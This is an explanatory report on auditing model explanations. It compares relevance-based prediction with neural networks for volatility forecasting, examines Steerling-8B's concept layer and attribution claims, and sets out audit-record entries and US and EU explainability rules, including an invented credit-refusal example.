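de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues, in *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models*, a student project at the MIT Sloan School of Management, forecast stock market volatility one month ahead with 11 similar variables. It isn't fully independent, since the students thank Turkington for a guest lecture and Kritzman teaches at the same school. The table shows the share of variance each method explained. A negative number means that always forecasting the average would have been better.

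| Method | Trained once, tested 2014–2025 | Retrained every year, tested 1996–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Relevance-based prediction, one cell | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Relevance-based prediction, 24 cells | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Recurrent network | −0.05 | −54.36 |
| Recurrent network, first trained on artificial data | −0.12 | −1.35 |

The networks had about 26,000 parameters but only about 300 training cases, and a score of −54 suggests that training failed. The study therefore doesn't show how relevance-based prediction compares with a good network.

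The students tested two versions of relevance-based prediction. The single-cell version, which used all the variables and the more relevant half of the cases, is easier to follow but did worse than linear regression. The other version averaged 24 cells. The students conclude that the method's advantage comes more from averaging over different sets of variables than from censoring the less relevant cases. An average of only the 12 cells without censoring, which were ordinary linear regressions, might have done as well, but the students didn't test this.

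De la Borbolla Monge and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of data with 600 cases each. The single cell explained more variance than linear regression in four of them, all with interactions between variables. With 25,000 cases, the recurrent network overtook linear regression on the two most complex kinds. They left relevance-based prediction out of this larger test because one cell took about eight minutes with only 1,000 cases. Their program was probably slow, since the formulas require fewer than half a million relevance values at that size, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds.

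### What remains hard to follow

The volatility test has 14 variables, which can be selected in 16,383 ways. Each selection can be paired with any of seven censoring rules: no censoring, or censoring 20%, 50% or 80% of the cases by either relevance or similarity. This makes 114,681 combinations, or cells. Czasonis and colleagues used 115 cells per forecast. Fifteen were always the same (the full linear regression and one regression for each variable), and the other 100 were random.

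The 5.0% for October 1987 is therefore an average of 115 weights, each calculated with its own variables and covariance matrix. A month can have a positive weight in some cells and a negative one in others, and the average doesn't show this. The 225 weights for January 2008 are averages of 25,875 cell weights. An auditor can recalculate all of them, but the resemblance between October 1987 and January 2008 no longer fully explains the 5.0%.

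Because the cells are random, part of any change in the weights from one month to the next may come from drawing different cells. Czasonis and colleagues don't report how much the weights vary between draws. An auditor can measure this variation by repeating a forecast with several random seeds, or avoid it by using the same cells every month.

The method measures a variable's importance as the average adjusted fit of the cells that include it, minus the average for the cells that don't. Implied volatility ranked first for both January 2008 and June 2014, so cells that included it looked more reliable on average, but the ranking doesn't show whether higher implied volatility raised the forecast. To find the input weight, the auditor has to change the variable and rerun the method.

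### Explicit and recovered weights on the five tests

| Test | Relevance-based prediction | Weights recovered from a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Do they add up to the forecast? | Yes, by construction | Approximately; the auditor has to measure the gap |
| Are they uniquely determined? | Yes, once the data, grid and random cells are fixed | Only for a given method; the last-layer and whole-run methods can give different weights |
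| Do they predict the effect of interventions? | Exactly for a changed outcome within one cell, approximately for the whole grid; for a deleted case, rerunning the formulas gives the effect | Approximately for a changed outcome; for a deleted case, the auditor has to retrain |
| Can a person read them? | Yes, as a list of dated cases, but each weight averages many cells | Yes, as a list of dated cases, but similarity depends on learned features without names |
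| Can an outsider reproduce them? | With the data, settings and random seed | With the data and parameters, and for the whole-run method also a full record of training |

The explicit weights do better on most of the tests, and the biggest practical difference is in the third. An auditor who doubts whether October 1987 belongs in the data can delete it and get a new forecast almost immediately, without the randomness of retraining a network.

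This helps someone who is still choosing a forecasting method, but it doesn't help much with a network already in use, because the weights of relevance-based prediction aren't the network's weights. The forecasts from relevance-based prediction had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the best network, so about a quarter of the variance in the network's forecasts was unrelated to them. Even identical forecasts could come from different weights. Because Czasonis and colleagues had the network's parameters and training data, and its last layer was linear, they could have recovered its 225 weights for January 2008 and checked whether it also relied on October 1987.

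## Language models trained to expose their own weighting

A developer can train a language model so that each output splits into labelled parts, as the company Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Guide Labs also sells the approach, and in June 2026 it launched an invitation-only platform that runs on the model (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026). Most of the evidence comes from the company's own technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

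### The concept layer

A concept bottleneck is a layer that turns an input into scores for named concepts, such as "sports" or "medicine", and predicts the output from those scores alone. Researchers proposed it for classifiers in 2020. A language model needs far more concepts than a classifier, and no list covers everything. Steerling-8B therefore has 33,732 named concepts, 101,196 unnamed ones learned without labels, and a remainder for whatever the concepts miss.

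The concept layer sits just before the last layer. For each token, it gives every concept an activation between 0 and 1 and keeps the 32 strongest named and 128 strongest unnamed concepts. It multiplies each activation by the concept's direction, a learned list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The remainder is the hidden state minus these products. Because the last layer is linear, each concept and the remainder contribute separately to a word's score.

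Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) and the last layer's weights for the word "dose" are (1, 2), so the word's score is 5:

| Part | Activation × direction | Contribution to "dose" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept "medicine" | 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| Remainder | (0.4, 0.5) | 1.4 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 5.0 |

The sum is exact only because of how the layer defines the remainder. If the layer had missed "medicine" and set its activation to 0, the remainder would have been (2, 0.5), contributing 3, and the total would still be 5. So an exact sum is not evidence that the concepts are right.

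To train the concepts, Guide Labs had a smaller model label about 11 billion passages with the concepts they contain. The labels apply to whole passages rather than individual words, so the training program calculates the probability that a concept occurs at least once among a passage's masked words. If the concept's activations on two masked words are 0.5 and 0.6, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The program penalizes the model when this probability doesn't match the label. Other penalties train the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones leave out, without duplicating them. The program also randomly drops part of the remainder so that the model can't rely on it too much.

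### How much of the prediction has a name

Concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction in the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, by the paper's measure. This measure adds the absolute contributions of the named and unnamed concepts and divides by the total, which also includes the remainder. In the example, this gives 3.6 / 5 = 72%, although only 32% comes from a named concept. An auditor should report the named share separately, which takes no extra model runs.

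Even a small remainder can determine the output. Suppose the concepts contribute 8 to both "safe" and "unsafe", while the remainder adds 1 to "safe" and subtracts 1 from "unsafe". The concept share is 89% for both words, but the choice between them depends entirely on the remainder. To explain why the model chose one word over another, an auditor should subtract one word's contributions from the other's, item by item.

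Guide Labs reports that dropping the remainder has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But training a smaller model without it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, from about 36% to 31%. An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no remainder. Guide Labs kept one in the released model because leaving it out reduced capability.

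### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, introduced in the first section, defines faithfulness as agreement (the scores predict the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance) and validity (training prepared the model for the altered states).

The contributions exactly predict the effect of editing a concept if the remainder is held fixed. For example, setting "medicine" to 0 in the concept layer then lowers the score of "dose" by 1.6, as the table implies. If the software recalculates the remainder after the edit, the score doesn't change, so an audit report has to state whether the remainder was fixed or recalculated. The contributions also don't predict how the rest of a passage will change once one word is different.

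Guide Labs steers the model with a different intervention, which adds a concept's direction to the hidden states in several earlier layers. The effect then passes through nonlinear steps. The first training stage did not include such edits, and roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strong the edit. Guide Labs then added four short training phases that did include them. Afterwards, a language model judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.07 to 1.25 for expressing the concept and from 0.97 to 1.06 for output quality. Before those phases, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality. Instruction tuning did not include such edits, so an auditor should test validity again on the chat version.

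Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents suppression as a way to fix harmful outputs after finding the concepts that "drove" them. Suppressing a concept directly lowers the scores of words associated with it. Those words can therefore disappear from an output even if the concept contributed little to it, so successful suppression is weak evidence that the concept caused the output.

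There has been little outside scrutiny. One objection, from a short forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, is that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have some effect, because their contributions are part of every word's score. But the objection does apply to the concepts' names. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. That name would mislead a reader even though the concept's contribution would correctly predict the effect of an edit.

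**Input words.** Most language models learn to predict the next word, but Steerling-8B learns to fill in missing ones. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the words in a text, and the model predicts the originals. It generates text by starting with a block of 64 masks and filling them in one at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about. Text with a missing word is therefore the kind of input the model normally handles. To keep this true after instruction tuning, Guide Labs masked prompts as well as answers during that stage.

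The paper defines a word's attribution as the drop in the output's score when a mask replaces the word. This definition meets both conditions, but the software uses integrated gradients instead, with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained only on the end points of the path from mask to word, because training never blends the two. The paper incorrectly describes the whole path as states the model was trained on.

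How much this matters depends on whether the other words stay fixed, which the formula doesn't specify. If they do, the exact integral equals the effect of masking the word, however the output changes along the path. If all the words change together, as is usual with integrated gradients, the two can differ widely. In the two-node network from the section on input weights, resetting the first input lowered the output by 3, but integrated gradients gave that input only 0.67. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics compares the scores with real masking. An auditor can avoid the problem by masking the word and running the model again.

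The software attributes Steerling-8B's outputs to training data by searching for similar passages. It does not measure how removing those passages from training would change the output. A separate embedding model turned each of the 11 billion training passages into 1,024 numbers, and compression reduced these to 64 bytes per passage, for an index of about 808 gigabytes. To find sources for an output, the software averages Steerling-8B's internal states over the passage it wrote. A small network converts the average into the embedding model's format, and the software returns the training passages whose numbers are most similar to the result.

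The paper says its method aims for "similarity not causation" because influence functions would be intractable at this scale. Yet the company's announcement says training data "drove" the output, and Guide Labs later wrote that documents "shaped" it. Both words imply causation, which the method can't establish because it never estimates what the model would have done without a given document.

It is doubtful that the search even reflects how Steerling-8B represents text. The small network learns to reproduce the numbers that the embedding model would give the same passage. If it did this perfectly, anyone could get the same list by running the embedding model on the output, without Steerling-8B. Guide Labs tested the index with 1,000 passages taken from it, and 96.8% appeared among their own top ten results. This shows that compression does little damage, but it doesn't show that the search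 finds the sources of an output.

| Attribution | Agreement | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Exact for an edit in the concept layer with the remainder fixed | Depends on the edit; the chat version needs its own test |
| Input words | Exact for direct masking; the auditor has to measure it for integrated gradients | Yes for masks, no for blends of mask and word |
| Training data | None, since similarity predicts no intervention | Not applicable |

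### Do people recognize the concepts?

Guide Labs built the list of concepts from 44 million passages. A language model gave each passage short tags, a program grouped similar tags, and the language model named the groups. The model could have given plausible names to groups that mean nothing to people, so the researchers ran a two-part study.

In the first part, nine people saw words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not its name. They covered 100 concepts and judged the words to form a recognizable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

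| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The names therefore fit well where the words form a concept, but the study tested the list, not Steerling-8B. To check what the model had learned, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words that concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5 after instruction tuning. The same language model had named the groups, so human ratings of these words would be better evidence.

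The list also limits what an auditor can find. About 33,600 of the named concepts describe the content of a text, and only eight labels concern alignment. An auditor might learn that "medicine" contributed to an answer but not that a tendency to please the user did, unless someone had added that tendency to the list.

### What the design costs

The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. This leaves out the labelling, for which another model had to process 1.5 trillion tokens. Guide Labs compares benchmark scores with those of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times more computing power in training:

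| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

The base model is about 11% below the average, close to the company's figure of about 10%. The instruction-tuned version, which people would use, is 26% below. The models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text, so neither gap measures how much the concept layer lowers performance.

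The scaling experiments isolate that penalty better, because Guide Labs trained otherwise similar models with and without the layer, using both gap-filling models and ordinary next-word models. As computing power increased, loss fell at least as fast with the layer as without it. The paper concludes that interpretability adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. It also acknowledges that the layer affects the smallest models most, where it makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, and that this exaggerates the improvement at larger sizes.

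The computing budgets the paper lists for models with the layer run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although it describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more computation than the largest of these models. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but there is no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer to compare Steerling-8B with.

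The concepts generally became easier to interpret as the models grew, but instruction tuning partly reversed this. The measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, so a named concept's contribution may be less distinct in the chat version.

### Making the inner layers readable

Steerling-8B's concept layer shows that "medicine" was active, but not how the 32 layers before it produced that activation. Weight-sparse transformers address this part of the problem by forcing most weights to zero during training, so that each node connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) pruned such models to the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with similar loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely impaired performance, which confirms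 that they were necessary for the task.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. An auditor would still need to calculate the contribution of each input, and couldn't tell from a readable circuit which training cases produced it.

PRISM, another 2026 design, comes closer to explicit weights on past cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes it as building each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Unlike the similarity scores in Steerling-8B's search, PRISM's weights are part of the prediction, but it operates at a much smaller scale.

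### The case for explaining ordinary models

Most audits concern a model already in use. Studying Steerling-8B in its place wouldn't explain that model, just as the weights of relevance-based prediction don't explain a neural network. The most capable models are also much more capable than Steerling-8B, and an auditor can't wait for developers to rebuild them to expose their own weighting.

Some of the advantages don't require training a new model from scratch. An ordinary language model also ends in a linear layer, so an auditor can split its hidden state into any chosen directions plus a remainder, and their contributions add up just as exactly. Developers can also fine-tune a model to get it used to inputs with missing words, a method the Guide Labs paper credits to earlier work. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also trains sparse models with "bridges", which translate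 between their internal states and those of an existing dense model.

Explaining a model after training can also reveal features that nobody thought to list. Steerling-8B still requires this work, since someone has to interpret its 101,196 unnamed concepts.

Guide Labs' best reply is that Steerling-8B's named concepts are fixed before training begins, whereas sparse autoencoders, which look for features after training, can find different ones with each random seed. Two auditors of Steerling-8B would therefore at least use the same named concepts. Finding out whether "medicine" would make the same contribution in a second training run would require training the model again.

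## What an audit file should record and what regulators ask

A second auditor can check a set of weights only if the first one wrote down every choice that affects them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, though they stress that it isn't an established standard. It covers the contributions of inputs but not weights on training data, so an audit file needs extra entries for those weights.

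### What to record

The first three items define the question by specifying the model and the exact output, what counts as an input, and the baseline. Four more describe the method, including how it fills in absent inputs, its mathematical guarantees, and its sample sizes and seeds. For the last three, which concern evidence, the auditor reports a sanity check such as randomizing the parameters, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

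Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a short record for a credit-risk model. The record gives no model version, so a second auditor couldn't tell whether they had the same model. It also reports no sampling error, but the contributions are exact only for the 1,000 reference cases used. Using 1,000 different cases would change the contributions somewhat, so the file should list the cases.

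The table adapts the checklist for an audit. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. In practice, the code changes whenever the file does.

| Entry | For input weights | Also needed for weights on past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, fingerprint of the parameter file, software versions | Training code; for whole-run weights, initial parameters and a full training record |
| Output | Probability, log-odds, logit or loss | Whether the weights multiply outcomes or errors |
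| Units | Columns, words or groups; any scaling, smoothing or removal of signs | What counts as one case, and how the auditor treated duplicates |
| Data | The input itself and the reference cases | Dated snapshot of the training data, with exclusions and corrections |
| Comparison point | Baseline and treatment of absent inputs | The average used to centre outcomes, or the network's initial prediction |
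| Settings | Path and number of steps, or sampling method | Penalty and its scaling, or curvature method and damping |
| Randomness | Seeds, number of repeats and spread | A separate seed for each source of randomness in training |
| Tests | Results of changing inputs, including failures | Results of changing the data and retraining |
| Remainder | Output minus baseline output and contributions | Gap between the weighted sum and the network's output |

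If the second auditor gets different weights, Sarpong and Commey suggest making sure both calculations use the same output, units, baseline and treatment of absent inputs, and then rerunning each with more samples or steps. A difference is a real disagreement only if it remains after these steps.

### An example record

This record is invented, including the bank, the applicant and all the numbers.

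| Entry | Loan refused on 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the model estimate a 31% risk of default? The bank refuses applications above 20%. |
| Model | Version 4.2; 14 inputs; linear last layer with 32 features; trained on squared error; fingerprint attached; in use since May 2026 |
| Output | Estimated probability of default, 0.310 |
| Baseline | 1,000 applicants accepted in 2025, list attached; average output 0.080 |
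| Input method | Integrated gradients with 200 steps, averaged over the 1,000 baseline applicants |
| Contributions | Debt-to-income ratio +0.104, missed payments +0.081, income +0.052, other 11 inputs −0.010 |
| Remainder | 0.310 − 0.080 − 0.227 = 0.003 |
| Sanity check | With random parameters, rank correlation with the original contributions is 0.05 |
| Changed inputs | Debt ratio cut from 55% to 30%: output 0.19. Missed payments cut from two to none: output 0.22 |
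| Repeats | Same top three inputs in five new draws of baseline applicants. In 25 retrained models, debt ratio ranks first in 17 and missed payments in 8 |
| Training data | 40,000 loans, snapshot of 3 March 2026; the bank has since deleted 212 at customers' request |
| Observation weights | Last-layer ridge regression, λ = 0.5, not multiplied by the number of cases; prediction 0.304, gap 0.006 |
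| Retraining | Removing the 50 loans with the largest weights moves the output by 0.011 on average over ten seeds; removing 50 random loans moves it by 0.010 |
| Known limits | Income and debt ratio are correlated, so the split between them depends on the method |
| Missing material | Checkpoints, which the bank did not keep |

The bank could tell this applicant that the debt ratio and the missed payments were the main reasons for the refusal. It could add that a debt ratio of 30% would have been enough for approval, but a clean payment record alone would not. The file doesn't support a claim that particular past loans led to the refusal, because removing them had about the same effect as removing random ones. The 212 deleted loans have no recovered weights.

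### Which weights the rules call for

None of the rules below requires weights on past cases, and only the US credit rules come close to requiring input weights.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Input weights | Observation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on banks' models | Current, but not enforceable | Optional | Optional |
| US rules on refusing credit | In force | In effect, to find the main reasons | No |
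| EU AI Act, information for users of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not by name, but they could help | No |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | As above | Possibly; the wording is unclear | No, only a description of the data |
| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | General start date has passed, but its current reach is disputable | Not by name, but an obvious way to comply | No |

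### US guidance on banks' models

In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, such as chatbots, but covers other AI models, such as networks that predict defaults or volatility.

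The guidance contains very little on explainability. Validators are supposed to assess a model's conceptual soundness, which includes its design, assumptions, choice of data and development testing. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. They don't define interpretability measures, so either kind of weight could qualify. A bank could instead choose benchmarking and compute no weights.

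The agencies say testing "evaluates whether a model performs as intended". It can include trying the model on new data, comparing alternative assumptions and methods, and critically assessing data quality. Banks should also compare the model's outputs with what later happened, even if its weights look plausible.

An audit file like the one above would help with "effective challenge", the agencies' term for critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. But the guidance isn't binding, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

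The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance excludes.

### US rules on refusing credit

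Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. If people who just passed average 18 and 25, income is the main reason, with a shortfall of 8 against 5. If all applicants average 16 and 35, payment history is the main reason, with a shortfall of 15 against 6.

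When a lender uses a neural network to refuse a loan, its notice to the applicant has to disclose the factors that actually led to the refusal. A natural way to identify them is to measure each input's contribution against a stated baseline. An auditor should test the largest contributions by changing those inputs. The weights given to past borrowers are irrelevant to the notice.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July. The amended rule removes liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programs, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Cooley lists no change to the notice of reasons. A lawsuit in Washington, DC, seeks to overturn the rule, according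 to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* from the NCLC, a US consumer law centre.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main transparency duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). A model that forecasts market volatility would not normally count as high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, organizations that use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output. The developer's instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output and, when appropriate, include relevant information about the training data. The article leaves the choice of explanation method open.

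The European Commission's *Annex IV* includes "the relevance of the different parameters" in its list of required technical documentation. If "parameters" means input variables, this is close to a request for input weights, but if it means the numbers stored in a network, the request makes little sense for a model with thousands of them. The list also requires the system's version, the origin of the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

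The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 86*, in a different chapter of the AI Act, gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by a decision based on most Annex III systems, if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organization that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Input contributions are an obvious way to identify those elements. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. The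 changed inputs in the example record would be more useful for that than the contributions.

It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use this right today. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date is still 2 August 2026. But a bank could contest the claim on two grounds: the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the rules for them apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An audit file should therefore record when the system first came into use and every design change since.

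### Who gets access

The AI Act gives access to certain official bodies, and what they get varies.

- **Notified bodies** are organizations that certify high-risk systems. They can get the trained model and its relevant parameters, but under the European Commission's *Annex VII* they first have to exhaust all other reasonable means. Among Annex III systems, they currently deal only with biometric ones, so this doesn't help with a credit model.
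- **Market surveillance authorities** enforce the Act in each country. They get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where their work requires it, according to the text of Article 74 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.
- **The AI Office**, part of the European Commission, can order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and keep relevant data. It can also appoint outside auditors. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for companies that refuse to submit to an investigation. The European Commission's *Article 75* limits the Office's exclusive role mainly to systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and to very large online platforms and search engines.

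None of these provisions mentions checkpoints. An order to keep data could cover them, but only if the developer still has them when the order arrives, so even an auditor with official powers should ask for checkpoints at the start. Official access also comes with a duty of confidentiality, as *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) explains, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the work.

A private auditor has to rely on a contract for access. A bank that buys its model often does too, since vendors may withhold code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance. In the EU, the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers will have to agree in writing on the technical access needed for compliance. An auditor working for that developer can ask for the agreement to cover parameters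 and data.

### What to conclude from a refusal

| Missing material | What the auditor can still do | What the report cannot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Change inputs and query the model | That the developer's own list of observation weights is correct |
| Training data | Test inputs and, with parameters, read attention weights | Anything about the weight of a past case |
| Checkpoints and training settings | With parameters and data, recover last-layer weights or estimate influence | That a suspicious case had no effect through the earlier layers |
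| Training code, or computing power to retrain | Recover and compare weights | That deleting a case would have changed the output |
| Queries and parameters | Review documents and test results | Any independently checked weight |

A developer may withhold material to protect trade secrets or personal data, so a refusal isn't evidence that the model is faulty. The auditor can offer to work on the developer's premises, or to have the developer run the auditor's code there. If the developer declines both, the report should list the affected questions as untested and identify any figures that came from the developer. It should also distinguish material the developer withheld from material that no longer exists. If a law or contract entitled the auditor to the material, the report should record the refusal as a finding.
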